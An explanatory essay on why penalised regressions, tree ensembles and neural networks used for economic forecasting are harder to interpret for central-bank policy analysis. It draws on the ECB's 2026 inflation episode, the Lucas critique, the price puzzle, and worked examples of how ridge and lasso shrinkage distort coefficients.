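# The interpretability cost of regularised and neural forecasting models in policy analysis

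## What policymakers need from an economic forecast

An economic forecast estimates where a quantity such as inflation, output or unemployment is heading. For decades, central banks and finance ministries relied on small statistical models or on larger ones based on economic theory. Many now also use machine learning, including regressions with a penalty on large coefficients, ensembles of decision trees, and neural networks. These methods can draw on hundreds of indicators at once and sometimes predict better than the older models. But they are harder to use for policy analysis, which means working out why to expect an outcome and how it would change under a different policy. This difficulty is the interpretability cost of the better prediction, and how much it matters depends on what the institution wants from a forecast.

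The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the 21 countries that use the euro and aims for 2% inflation, has faced a forecasting problem for most of 2026. War broke out in the Middle East at the end of February, and energy prices surged. Battistini and Trebbi (2026), two of the bank's economists, report in *Demand or supply-driven?* that euro-area inflation rose from 1.9% in February to 2.8% in June. It reached 4.0% in October. The ECB raised the rate it pays on banks' deposits in June and again in September, to 2.50%, and left it there in October.

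The first estimate of inflation for November was 3.7%. Xinhua's *Eurozone inflation falls to 3.7 pct in November* (2026) reports two observations by Bert Colijn, an economist at the bank ING, that have different implications. He noted that core inflation, which excludes energy, food, alcohol and tobacco, was back at its pre-war level because firms were mostly absorbing higher energy costs in their profit margins. But he also said that firms might only be delaying price rises. Inflation will fade with energy prices if firms keep absorbing the costs, but it will spread if they are only delaying. The ECB cannot wait to find out, because a rate rise takes several quarters to slow the economy. The Irish Times' *Euro zone inflation eases but December rate hike still likely* (2026) still described a third rise in December as likely.

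### What a rate-setting committee asks for

A monetary policy committee wants an inflation forecast for a year or two ahead, with a range of risks around it. It also wants to know what drives the forecast, why it has changed since last quarter and what a different interest rate would do, and it wants an explanation of all this that it can give in public. Genberg and Karagedikli (2021), in *Machine Learning and Central Banks*, give much the same list, based on their experience of central banking: summarise the data, forecast, weigh the risks, analyse causes and scenarios, then decide and justify the decision. Forecast accuracy directly helps with only some of these tasks.

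The ECB's *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, June 2026* (2026) give a baseline projection, the official central forecast, of 3.0% inflation in 2026, 2.3% in 2027 and 2.0% in 2028. They also include three scenarios that differ in the size and duration of the energy shock. Inflation in 2027 averages 1.8% in the milder scenario, 3.0% in the adverse one and 5.3% in the severe one, where wages and other prices react strongly. President Christine Lagarde used this range to defend the June rate rise, calling it "robust across a range of scenarios" in the ECB's *Monetary policy statement* (2026) of 11 June.

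The staff attached no probabilities to the scenarios, and economists disagree about whether that is good enough. A density forecast would instead give a probability to every possible outcome. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024 and advised it to replace its fan charts, a kind of density forecast, with scenarios. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, thinks a central bank needs both, because scenarios cover only the risks that somebody chose to include. Her view is reasonable, since a committee would treat a one-in-five chance of 5.3% inflation very differently from a one-in-fifty chance.

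Policymakers need to know why a forecast has been revised. Between March and June, the baseline projection rose by 0.4 percentage points for 2026 and 0.3 for 2027. The staff attributed this largely to higher assumptions about energy and food prices, including stronger knock-on effects on other prices. A committee member who disagrees with the energy price assumption knows which part of the forecast to change. She would find the revision much harder to challenge if it had come from small changes to several hundred coefficients after another quarter of data was added.

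It is hard to use a central-bank forecast to judge a different interest rate, because every such forecast already contains an assumption about the bank's own future rates. Some banks hold the rate constant in their projections. The ECB and the Bank of England, as Coroneo describes, use the path that financial markets expect, which can be badly wrong. In 2010–11, investors expected British rate rises that never came. The central banks of Canada, Norway, Sweden and New Zealand let the model generate a path. When a forecast uses market expectations, a baseline projection of 2.0% for 2028 is no argument for leaving rates alone, since it already includes the rate changes that investors expected. To estimate the effect of another path, staff need a model that credibly explains how interest rates affect spending and prices.

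Fabio Panetta, the governor of the Bank of Italy, writes in *Monetary Policy and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2025) that central banks that gained independence after the inflation of the 1970s and early 1980s had to justify their decisions, and that publishing forecasts became part of how they did so. Published forecasts also influence investors' expectations, which in turn affect inflation. Coroneo observes that forecasters often keep their models simpler than they need to be because complexity obscures how policy affects the economy. Genberg and Karagedikli doubt that a central bank could ever justify a decision by pointing to an algorithm.

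### Why the drivers matter

A central bank needs to know what is causing inflation, because the right response depends on it. Genberg and Karagedikli contrast this with a driverless car, which has to detect a pedestrian and stop regardless of where she is coming from.

When households and governments try to buy more than the economy can produce, prices rise and unemployment falls. Higher interest rates restrain spending, which corrects both. For this reason, as Schnabel (2026) points out in *Navigating inflation and employment in an era of supply shocks and AI*, a central bank with only a mandate for stable prices would react to a change in demand in the same way as one that also has an employment mandate.

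An energy shock raises prices and lowers output. A rate rise then reduces inflation but lowers output further, and it doesn't increase the supply of oil. It may also take effect too late. In June the ECB's staff expected inflation to drop to 2.3% by the second quarter of 2027, mostly because the jump in energy prices would by then have fallen out of the year-on-year comparison. Battistini and Trebbi therefore write that demand-driven inflation calls for a firm response and supply-driven inflation for "a more careful assessment".

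Careful assessment can still end in a rate rise, as it did twice in 2026. Workers who have lost purchasing power may win higher wages, and firms may raise other prices to pay for them, so that inflation outlasts the shock that started it. ECB policymakers saw no material sign of these second-round effects at their October meeting and held rates, according to The Brussels Times' *ECB holds rates steady despite inflation surge and tightening financial conditions* (2026).

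Economists cannot observe demand and supply shocks directly, so they infer them from how prices and output move together. Battistini and Trebbi did this with monthly surveys that ask European firms how they expect their prices and activity to change over the next three months. They estimated a model that predicts each series from the recent past of both, then divided the movements it failed to predict into demand shocks, which move expected prices and activity in the same direction, and supply shocks, which move them in opposite directions. By this method, the rise in price expectations after February 2026 came mainly from supply, with demand pressure roughly flat. In 2022, when firms' price expectations were about two standard deviations higher, demand dominated.

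Unexpected changes like these, each with one identified cause, are called structural shocks. The rule that identifies them comes from economic theory. Battistini and Trebbi could not have derived it from data on prices and activity alone, however much they collected.

Experts can disagree about what caused the same rise in inflation. Vasques (2026), in *ECB rate hike looms as energy shock pushes inflation to 3.3%*, reports that ECB economists Kristina Barauskaitė Griškevičienė and Claus Brand attribute around 90% of the increase in energy inflation between January and May 2026 to adverse energy supply, and the surge of 2021–22 to a mixture of large supply and demand factors. Giannone and Primiceri (2024), in *The drivers of post-pandemic inflation*, concluded that unexpectedly strong demand was the predominant cause of that earlier surge, in both the euro area and the United States. They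 made the case again in November 2026 in the Brookings podcast episode *What really drove post-pandemic inflation?* (2026). Both pairs of economists work from much the same history of prices and output, so much of their disagreement probably comes from how they separate the effects of supply and demand.

### The families of model

The table summarises in one line how each main family of forecasting models produces an inflation forecast. The families are ordered roughly from the purely predictive to the most theory-based.

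| Family | How it produces a number |
|---|---|
| Neural network | Passes the indicators through layers of weighted sums and simple curves; training adjusts the weights until the output fits past inflation |
| Tree ensemble (random forest, gradient boosting) | Combines many decision trees, each of which asks yes-or-no questions ("did oil rise by more than 10%?") and returns a value based on past periods with the same answers |
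| Penalised regression | Multiplies each indicator by a coefficient and adds up the results, with a penalty (ridge and lasso are the usual ones) that pulls the coefficients towards zero |
| Autoregression | Multiplies recent values of inflation itself by coefficients and adds them up |
| Factor model | Condenses many indicators into a few common movements and forecasts from those |
| Vector autoregression (VAR) | Forecasts several variables together, each from the recent past of all of them |
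| Structural VAR | Adds assumptions to a VAR, such as Battistini and Trebbi's rule, that separate one cause from another |
| Semi-structural model | Solves a system of equations for spending, wages, prices and so on, which takes its broad shape from theory and much of its detail from data |
| Structural model (in central banks, usually a "DSGE" model: dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) | Works out the path on which households, firms and the central bank all act on their assumed aims and constraints |

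The ordering follows the econometrician Adrian Pagan's old idea that central banks trade off consistency with theory against consistency with data. Genberg and Karagedikli draw this trade-off as a frontier, with DSGE models towards the theory end and machine learning at the data end, beside the plain VAR. Buckmann and Potjagailo (2025), of the Bank of England, use a similar range in *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods*. Most central banks use models from several points along it. Panetta explains that the Bank of Italy uses more statistical models for the next few months and more theoretical ones for the medium and long term, and that semi-structural models remain a central tool because they are reasonably consistent with both data and theory.

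A family of models can move along the range. Christopher Sims proposed VARs in 1980 because he was dissatisfied with the models of the time, and plain VARs contain very little theory. Genberg and Karagedikli argue that VARs became influential in monetary policy only once economists had added restrictions that gave the results an economic meaning. They expect machine learning to need the same kind of restrictions. Buckmann and Potjagailo describe early attempts to add them, and acknowledge that a machine-learning model with such restrictions is still a predictive tool.

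### Two separate losses

Most models at the predictive end are reduced-form models, which capture statistical associations in past data but do not identify causes. The equations of a structural model represent behaviour or causal mechanisms, so an economist can change the policy in the model and work out the effects. Her answer may be wrong if the equations are wrong, but the question at least makes sense within the model.

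Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model's inputs lead to its output. Buckmann and Potjagailo stress that a model can be interpretable in this sense whether or not it agrees with economic theory or predicts well. An autoregression with two coefficients, for example, contains almost no economic theory, but anyone can check its forecast by hand. Neural networks and random forests are black-box models. Each step is simple, such as comparing a number with a threshold or taking a weighted sum, and someone could write all the steps down, but they are too numerous and interdependent for a person to follow.

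A central bank that replaces a traditional model with a neural network can lose the ability to see how a forecast was produced. This makes it hard to identify the indicators behind the forecast, explain a revision or account for the forecast to the public. The bank may also lose any basis for saying what a policy would do, such as setting a different interest rate, because the associations in the model need not be causal. For the same reason, it becomes harder to say what is driving inflation, since an indicator can help to predict inflation without causing it.

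The second loss can occur even when a model is easy to understand. A regression that forecasts inflation only from the prices that surveyed firms expect to charge is simple and might forecast quite well. But if an official persuaded the firms to report lower expected prices, the forecast would fall while the firms' costs stayed the same.

Opacity can also occur alone, as in a semi-structural model with so many equations that only the staff who maintain it can explain why its forecast moved. Opacity and the lack of a causal interpretation therefore need different remedies. Making a neural network perfectly legible would show its associations clearly, but would not establish causal effects. The economist Susan Athey, whom Genberg and Karagedikli quote, says that outside randomised experiments, inferring causes requires assumptions beyond those needed for prediction, and that analysts typically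 cannot test these assumptions directly.

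## Why an accurate forecasting model can mislead about policy

A made-up economy with a single interest rate shows how even a simple, accurate forecasting model can give the wrong answer about policy.

Suppose next year's inflation equals s − 0.5r, where r is the central bank's interest rate and s is price pressure that the bank can see coming, such as rising energy costs. Both are measured in percentage points from their usual levels. Raising the rate by one point lowers inflation by half a point. The bank follows the rule r = s + u, so it raises its rate when it sees price pressure. The term u covers everything else that moves the rate, such as a new committee member or a misjudgement, and is unrelated to s. The variance of s is 1 and that of u is 0.25, so s typically strays about one point from its average and u about half a point.

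A forecaster outside the bank sees only inflation and the interest rate r, and fits a straight line that predicts inflation from r. The line's slope is the covariance of inflation and r divided by the variance of r. The variance of r is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and its covariance with price pressure s is 1, so a one-point higher rate comes with 1/1.25 = 0.8 points more price pressure on average. A one-point higher rate also lowers inflation by 0.5 points, so the slope is 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.30.

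The forecaster is right that an investor who sees a rate one point above normal should expect inflation to be 0.3 points above normal. The line accounts for 36% of the variance of inflation and, if s and u follow bell curves, no other forecast based on the interest rate alone would do better. Given enough data, a neural network trained on the same two series would learn the same line. But if the committee sets the rate one point higher than price pressure calls for, inflation falls by half a point, while the line predicts a rise of 0.3 points. Although the model is a single number that anybody can read, interpreting that number as the effect of a rate rise gets even the direction wrong.

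### The price puzzle

Sims found in 1992 that vector autoregressions (VARs) often show inflation rising for several quarters after an unexpected rate rise before it falls, a pattern economists call the price puzzle. The leading explanation, given in the textbook *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), is that the central bank raises rates when it sees signs of future inflation that the VAR leaves out. The inflation the bank was reacting to then appears in the VAR as an effect of the rate rise.

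*Anticipatory Monetary Policy and the ‘Price Puzzle’* (2017), by economists at the Reserve Bank of Australia, estimated a VAR on quarterly data from 1990 to 2015. It found that an unexpected one-point rise in the bank's rate raised quarterly inflation by 0.1 points for about a year. The inflation equation on its own gave a rise of 0.18 points in the following quarter. Splitting the response into its parts showed that weaker output and a stronger exchange rate lowered inflation, as theory predicts. The rise in inflation came from the direct link between the interest rate and later inflation, which is where the bank's foresight would show up.

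Rusnak, Havranek and Horvath surveyed 70 VAR studies covering 31 countries and found the price puzzle in half of them. They thought the true share was probably higher, because journals are less likely to publish a result that looks wrong. They attributed the puzzle mostly to misspecified models.

If missing information causes the puzzle, adding that information should remove it. Sims added commodity prices, which often rise before inflation does. Bernanke, Boivin and Eliasz condensed many economic series into a few common factors, and the puzzle disappeared from US data. Adding commodity prices alone is less reliable, since about half of the survey's estimates that include them still show the puzzle.

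The made-up economy suggests why the problem is so often only partly fixed. If the forecaster gets a second indicator, equal to s plus an unrelated error with variance 0.25, the variance of the forecast errors falls from 0.20 to 0.11 and the coefficient on the interest rate drops from +0.30 to −0.06. The sign is now right, but the size is only about a ninth of the true effect, because the rate still contains some information about s that the indicator lacks. A forecaster who judged the model by its accuracy, or by whether its signs made sense, would accept it even though the estimated effect was far too small.

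In Australia, the puzzle remained even with better information. The Reserve Bank's economists removed from the interest rate any systematic response to the bank's own forecasts, a method that had eliminated the puzzle for the United States and Britain. They also tried a measure of monetary policy surprises. Inflation still rose after a tightening in their estimates. They concluded that VARs would not give credible estimates of the interest rate's effect on inflation until somebody found a robust solution to the puzzle. Their result weakens the standard explanation, at least for Australia, but it isn't a good reason to believe that higher rates cause inflation. The same economists point out that very tight policy in the United States and Britain in 1979–82, and in Australia in 1989–90, came before large falls in inflation.

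The true effect may also be small, which makes it easier to miss. Enzinger, Gechert and colleagues (2025), in *The overstated effects of conventional monetary policy on output and prices*, corrected the results of 409 studies for the tendency to publish only strong findings. After the correction, a one-point rate rise is unlikely to lower prices by more than 0.25%. If the true effect in the made-up economy were −0.25 instead of −0.5, the forecaster's slope would be +0.55.

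### When the bank changes its rule

The slope also depends on how the bank behaves. If the bank responds more strongly to price pressure, with the rule r = 1.5s + u, the slope falls from +0.30 to +0.10, even though the effect of the interest rate on inflation stays at −0.5.

| Rate rise for each point of price pressure | Slope of the forecaster's line | Variance of inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.50 | 0.63 |
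| 1 | +0.30 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | +0.10 | 0.13 |
| 2 | −0.03 | 0.06 |

A committee that read the +0.30 slope as causal would conclude that its rate rises were raising inflation, and would raise rates less in response to price pressure. If it halved its response, the variance of inflation would double and the forecaster's slope would rise to +0.50, which would look like even stronger evidence that rate rises cause inflation.

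American data show some sign of this pattern. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* reports that the price puzzle is concentrated in 1960–79, when the Federal Reserve did not raise rates enough to contain inflation, and is much smaller or absent after 1983. *The cost channel of monetary policy* (2021) similarly describes the Fed responding to the supply shocks of the 1960s and 1970s with rate rises too small to stop prices climbing. The Australian data don't fit the pattern, because the interest rate's coefficient was close to zero in the early 1990s and took the wrong sign mainly from the late 1990s, when the central bank was already targeting inflation.

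A rule change also makes the forecasts worse. If the forecaster keeps using the slope of +0.30 after the bank has moved to 1.5, the variance of the forecast errors is 0.20, compared with 0.13 from always predicting average inflation. Re-estimating the line would reduce the variance to 0.10, so a forecaster who keeps the model up to date would hardly notice a problem.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas raised a general objection, now known as the Lucas critique, to the large forecasting models of the time. He accepted that the models forecast well, but noticed that forecasters kept refitting their equations and adjusting them after a run of errors. They would not need to do this if the equations described something fixed, so good short-term forecasts were no evidence that a model could simulate the effects of a new policy. The same applies to a neural network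 that a central bank retrains every quarter.

Lucas's argument goes further than the made-up economy, where the −0.5 never changes. The equations of a forecasting model summarise the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what people expect policymakers to do. If firms come to believe that the bank will react strongly to price pressure, they may raise their prices less when costs go up, which would also change the relation between inflation, s and r.

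One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such tax changes by assuming that firms took each one to be permanent. But if a credit comes and goes, firms that expect it to vanish next year hurry to buy now. Lucas calculated that a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one would affect the capital that firms want to hold about 4.5 times as much as the assumption of a permanent credit implies. He thought that a more realistic treatment of delays would reduce this number somewhat, but that the effect would still be several times larger than under that assumption.

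### Sims's reply

Sims (1982) argued in *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models* that estimates from past data can still guide policy, even though some policy changes alter the economy's equations. He called the Lucas critique "a cautionary footnote" to policy analysis. In his view, permanent changes of rule are rare, and most decisions are adjustments that the public has seen before and knows may be reversed, so people have little reason to change how they behave. A third rate rise by the ECB in December would be an adjustment of this kind, whereas a switch to a 4% inflation target would be a permanent change of rule.

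Sims compared the problem to a tax on peanuts. The effect of the tax depends on how both buyers and growers behave. But if the government has often changed the tax for reasons unrelated to peanuts, such as its need for revenue, an economist can project the effect of the next change by comparing past taxes with past peanut prices, without working out how either group behaves. The term u in the interest-rate example corresponds to those revenue needs, so a regression of inflation on u alone gives −0.5, the true effect.

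*Are Forecasting Models Usable for Policy Analysis?* (Sims, 1986) answers yes, provided the model includes assumptions that separate how policymakers set policy from how the public responds. Sims argued that regression mixes the two, so his answer does not support reading the forecasting model's +0.30 as the effect of policy. Economists have since developed several methods that use such assumptions to recover policy effects.

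Lucas argued that a model may be unreliable even for the next few quarters, because some policy changes affect behaviour at once. In his example, people immediately spend a larger share of their after-tax income when a government announces a temporary income-tax surcharge. Sims saw this as a case of the familiar problem that statistical models become unreliable under conditions far from those in which they were estimated. He added that a series of ordinary steps can also take policy far from past experience. If past changes have gone up and down at random, twelve 3% rises in a row are as unusual as a single 25% jump.

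*Empirical Analysis of Policy Interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2002) gives central banks a way to check whether a policy change is ordinary. Its model of the US economy uses six monthly series from 1959 to 1998 and divides the Fed's interest rate into a systematic response to the economy and an unpredictable remainder. For any proposed path of the interest rate, Leeper and Zha calculate whether the remainders it requires are in line with past ones. Many of the changes that the Fed considers pass this test. In the interest-rate example, u has a standard deviation of half a point, so a surprise of half a point is ordinary. A surprise of three points would be six standard deviations, and firms would reasonably conclude that the bank had a new rule.

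Sims's argument is more convincing than Lucas's for routine rate decisions. Lucas's warning applies most strongly to untried policies, such as a central bank's first programme of bond purchases, because past data contain no comparable variation. For some decades, though, most academic economists sided with Lucas. Sims (2012), in *Statistical Modeling of Monetary Policy and Its Effects*, recalled that they nearly stopped working on models for policy advice, while central banks kept using their own with little outside help.

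### Decisions that need only a forecast

Some policy decisions don't depend on a causal effect. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with an example about rain. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only the chance of rain, since umbrellas don't affect the weather, whereas someone considering a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

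They express the difference in a formula. Let X be the decision, Y the outcome and P the payoff, which depends on both. The gain from a small change in X is

dP/dX = ∂P/∂X + (∂P/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

The term ∂P/∂X is the direct benefit of the decision X, and its size usually depends on the outcome Y. An umbrella is more useful in a downpour, so estimating this benefit requires predicting Y. The term ∂Y/∂X is the effect of the decision on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal inference. It is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain. A rain dance has no direct benefit, so only its effect on rain matters.

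Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement for older Americans. The operation is painful and takes months to recover from, so a patient who dies within the year gains little. They used a lasso, a penalised regression, to predict deaths between one and twelve months after surgery. They trained it on 3,305 variables from the insurance claims of 65,395 patients, then tested it on another 32,695. Of the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, 24% died in that period, compared with about 4% of all patients. They estimated that giving the high-risk patients' operations to eligible people with an average risk would avoid about 10,500 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year.

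"Prediction Policy Problems", which predicts deaths among patients who have had a hip or knee replaced, leaves out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them. If those deaths were included, the decision to operate would affect the outcome, and the problem would no longer be one of pure prediction. The paper also considers whether the riskiest patients might benefit most from new joints. These patients were no higher on measures such as the number of visits to a doctor for joint pain, which is reassuring but indirect evidence.

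Many other decisions look like umbrella problems but qualify only partly. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of bail, where a judge must predict whether a defendant would commit a crime if released. Jail does change the outcome, but its effect is largely known in advance, because a defendant in custody cannot offend outside. The harder problem is that nobody observes what jailed defendants would have done if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, therefore stresses that the gains from an algorithm depend on an unbiased comparison with decisions that judges did not take. Hiring poses a similar problem. *Productivity and Selection*, by Chalfin and colleagues, treats the choice of teachers and police officers as a prediction problem, but an employer sees the later performance only of the people it hired.

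Tax audits raise Lucas's problem on a smaller scale. Pereira (2025), in *Predictive economics*, classes audit selection as a predictive task by nature and cites compliance gains from using machine learning for it. A tax office can rank returns by predicted evasion without knowing why people evade. But once taxpayers work out which entries attract an audit, they can change those entries. Susan Athey discusses this risk of manipulation in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*. Pereira also accepts that Lucas's critique applies when people adapt strategically.

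Setting an interest rate takes more than prediction, because the purpose is to change inflation. In the made-up economy, a committee that wants inflation at its usual level should set r = 2s. To do so, it needs a forecast of s and must know that the effect of the rate is −0.5. A black-box model might help with the forecast, but even forecasting is difficult because past inflation reflects price pressure after the bank has responded to it. If the bank had always followed r = 2s + u, inflation would equal −0.5u and would have no correlation with s. A forecaster who kept only the indicators correlated with past inflation would discard s, the one the committee most needs to watch.

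A central bank can judge some of its forecasting models almost entirely on their accuracy. A model of next month's inflation is one example, because today's rate decision can do little about inflation that soon. The same is true of models of events abroad that the bank's rates barely affect. The Australian economists assumed in their VAR that US output and commodity prices do not respond to Australian interest rates, which is reasonable for a country of that size. The Fed could not assume this about its own rates. Accuracy is not enough for a model of inflation two years ahead, because by then the bank's rate decisions do affect inflation.

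### Predicting outcomes and estimating coefficients

Nobody had to interpret any of the 3,305 variables in the joint-replacement model. Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on that model, and Jann Spiess generalised this point in *Machine Learning: An Applied Econometric Approach* (2017) by distinguishing tasks that need a good estimate of an outcome (ŷ) from tasks that need a good estimate of a coefficient (β̂). Machine-learning methods are designed to predict outcomes, and good predictions do not guarantee good coefficient estimates.

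Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with two predictors. An ordinary regression estimates the first coefficient as 1, give or take 0.001, and the second as 4, give or take 10. Using the second estimate would make most forecasts worse because it is so noisy, so a good forecaster moves it towards zero or drops the variable. An official who controls the second variable and reads the model as a guide to policy would conclude that the variable has little or no effect, when the data were too noisy to tell.

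In the interest-rate example, an ordinary regression with enough data can estimate the slope of +0.30 to any desired precision, but the effect of the rate is still −0.5. A coefficient can therefore mislead a policymaker either because the method distorted it to improve the forecast or because it accurately measures an association that is not an effect. Machine-learning models used for policy can have both problems at once. The distortion also makes it risky to draw conclusions from which variables a model keeps, since a lasso may keep one indicator in one sample and a close substitute in the next, with hardly any change in its forecasts.

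## What shrinkage and variable selection do to a model's coefficients

An economist who wants to forecast inflation from 130 monthly indicators must estimate 130 coefficients from a few hundred months of data. Ordinary least squares, the standard method, chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors on past data. With so many coefficients, it also fits noise in the sample and so predicts new data poorly. If there are more indicators than months, it has no unique solution. Regularisation, or shrinkage, adds a penalty for large coefficients. This usually improves forecasts, but each coefficient then depends on the penalty as well as the data.

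### Ridge, lasso and elastic net

Suppose the economist measures every indicator in standard deviations from its average, so that the penalty doesn't depend on the units. Let MSE be the average squared error on past data and βⱼ the coefficient on indicator j. The three most common methods choose the coefficients that minimise these sums:

Ridge: MSE + λ Σ βⱼ²

Lasso: MSE + λ Σ |βⱼ|

Elastic net: MSE + λ₁ Σ |βⱼ| + λ₂ Σ βⱼ²

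When λ is zero, all three are ordinary least squares. As λ grows, the coefficients move towards zero and the forecast moves towards the past average of the outcome. Forecasters usually try many values of λ and keep the one that best predicts data they left out of the estimation.

When the indicators are uncorrelated, ridge divides every coefficient by 1 + λ, while lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by λ/2, stopping if it reaches zero. With λ = 0.1, ridge turns coefficients of 0.40 and 0.04 into 0.36 and 0.036, and lasso turns them into 0.35 and exactly 0. Ridge therefore gives a dense model, which keeps every indicator with a small weight, and lasso gives a sparse one, which drops most of them. Elastic net also drops indicators, but tends to keep or drop closely related ones together.

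Choosing a penalty also means making an assumption about the economy. In Bayesian statistics, a forecaster states her beliefs about the coefficients before seeing the data as a probability distribution, called a prior, and then updates it. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* (Fava and Lopes, 2020) explains that the ridge coefficients are the most probable ones if the prior is a bell curve centred on zero. For the lasso coefficients, the corresponding prior is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and fatter tails. Someone who uses a lasso is in effect assuming that most indicators contribute almost nothing and a few contribute a lot.

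A lasso coefficient of zero is not evidence that the indicator is probably irrelevant. In Bayesian terms, the lasso reports only the single most probable set of coefficients under a Laplace prior. That set can contain exact zeros, even though both the prior and the posterior distribution give no probability to a coefficient being exactly zero.

Shrinkage does not correct a coefficient that reflects an association rather than a causal effect. In the made-up economy of the previous section, a ridge penalty of 0.1 reduces the forecaster's slope from +0.30 to +0.27. Heavier penalties bring it closer to zero, but none makes it negative, and the true effect is −0.5.

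### Shrinkage in large vector autoregressions

Vector autoregressions (VARs) with more than a handful of variables need shrinkage. Gruber and Kastner (2023), in *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*, forecast 21 quarterly series for the US economy. With four quarters of history for each series, every equation has 84 coefficients and a constant, so there are 1,785 parameters to estimate from 242 quarters of data.

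The usual remedy is the Minnesota prior, which Robert Litterman described in 1986. It assumes that a variable's own past matters more than the past of other variables, and that recent quarters matter more than distant ones. In one version that Gruber and Kastner use, the prior variance of a coefficient is 0.16/r² on a variable's own value r quarters ago and 0.004/r² on another variable's value, after an adjustment for units. The prior standard deviation is therefore 0.40 for a variable's own value one quarter ago and 0.06 for another variable's. Four quarters back, these fall to 0.10 and 0.016.

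Large Bayesian VARs became popular partly because of work on ridge regression. De Mol and co-authors showed in 2008 that ridge regression gives nearly the same forecasts as a factor model when the data set is large and the indicators are strongly correlated, according to *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2025). Macroeconomic indicators such as output, employment, orders and consumption rise and fall together, so shrinkage loses little because it mostly preserves the movements they share.

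For policy analysis, the main benefit of a large VAR is that it can include commodity prices and other series whose absence may cause the price puzzle. But the prior also shrinks the coefficients that policymakers care about. In the inflation equation, it pulls the coefficient on last quarter's interest rate towards zero, as it does the coefficients on all variables other than inflation. Suppose the data alone put that coefficient at −0.20 with a standard error of 0.10. A prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.063 moves the estimate to about −0.06. This may well improve the forecasts, but anyone who uses −0.06 to measure how inflation responds to the interest rate is relying more on Litterman's prior beliefs than on the data.

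Hauzenberger, Huber and Onorante (2020), in *Combining Shrinkage and Sparsity in Conjugate Vector Autoregressive Models*, point out that even very small coefficients each carry some uncertainty, and that thousands of them can make a forecast's range of error too wide. They therefore estimated a VAR with a Minnesota prior and then set its negligible coefficients to zero. With 240 quarters of standardised data, the usual settings of their rule would remove any coefficient smaller than about 0.16 and leave one of 0.5 almost unchanged. Removing the negligible coefficients often improved forecasts of US output, inflation and short-term interest rates. In turbulent periods such as the global financial crisis, it could make the range of error too narrow, though the loss of accuracy was never large.

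### Two predictors that move together

An example shows how correlated indicators affect the coefficients. Suppose next year's inflation depends on firms' wage costs, with a coefficient of 1, and on random noise. A survey in which managers describe the pressure on their costs has a correlation of 0.9 with actual wage costs but no effect of its own on inflation. Both indicators have a variance of 1, so the variance in inflation explained by wage costs is also 1. The table gives the coefficients each method would find with unlimited data and how much of that explained variance it loses.

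| Method | Wage costs | Survey | Explained variance given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.015 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Elastic net, both penalties 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.022 |

Ridge gives the survey almost a quarter of the total weight although the survey has no effect, and loses only 1.5% of the explained variance. Wage costs and the survey usually rise together, so the data contain much more information about their combined effect than about the effect of either one alone. Their common movement has a variance of 1.9, and the gap between them has a variance of 0.1. With a penalty of 0.1, ridge keeps 1.9/(1.9 + 0.1), or 95%, of the effect of the common movement, but only 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1), or half, of the effect of the gap. This barely affects the forecasts, which depend almost entirely on the common movement,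 but it distorts the estimate of which indicator matters, which depends entirely on the gap.

An official who read the ridge coefficients as causal effects would think that making managers less pessimistic could lower inflation, and would underestimate the effect of wages by more than a quarter. The forecast is also vulnerable to changes in how the indicators relate to each other. If the survey changed its question and the answers no longer tracked wages at all, the loss of explained variance would rise from 0.015 to 0.126. A policy that changed how managers respond could have the same effect.

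With unlimited data, the lasso drops the survey and comes close to the true model, but real samples are small and noisy. Suppose wage costs explain 10% of the variance of inflation and the economist has 100 observations. As she lowers the penalty from a high level, the indicator most strongly correlated with inflation in her sample enters the lasso first. The true correlations are 0.316 for wage costs and 0.285 for the survey, a gap of 0.03, but the gap in a sample varies around this with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The irrelevant survey therefore enters first in about 23% of samples.

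More data help, but slowly. With 400 observations, or 33 years of monthly data, the survey still comes first in about 7% of samples. If the two indicators have a correlation of 0.99, which is not unusual for two measures of the same thing, the survey comes first in 41% of samples of 100 observations.

The forecaster may never notice the mistake. A model with the survey alone explains 8.1% of the variance of inflation instead of 10%, a difference that is hard to detect with 100 observations. But if the survey stopped tracking wages, the model's forecasts would be worse than predicting average inflation.

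### How unstable the selection is

Mullainathan and Spiess found this kind of instability in a model of American house prices. They divided a housing survey into ten parts and fitted a lasso to each. Every lasso left out more than half of the variables. Few variables were kept every time or dropped every time, yet the ten models predicted about equally well. According to Chi and colleagues, De Mol and co-authors had already found that lasso was about as accurate as ridge in macroeconomic forecasting, but that its choice of predictors was unstable.

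*Random Subset Averaging* (2025) explains that many different models fit about equally well when predictors are correlated or their signals are weak. A small change in the data or the penalty can therefore change which model is selected. *Bad estimation, good prediction* (Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman, 2025) describes an extreme case from medicine, in which several different lists of 70 genes predicted breast cancer survival equally well in a single data set.

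Bratsberg and colleagues also explain how a model can predict well with the wrong coefficients. They assume that a few unobserved factors drive both the outcome and all the predictors. Every predictor carries some information about the factors, so the best model is dense. They prove that a lasso can still predict well, because it needs only a few predictors that closely track each factor. For the same reason, the bound on its error falls as the number of predictors grows. They developed the theory for genetic data, but its assumptions are essentially those of the factor model that economists use for business cycles.

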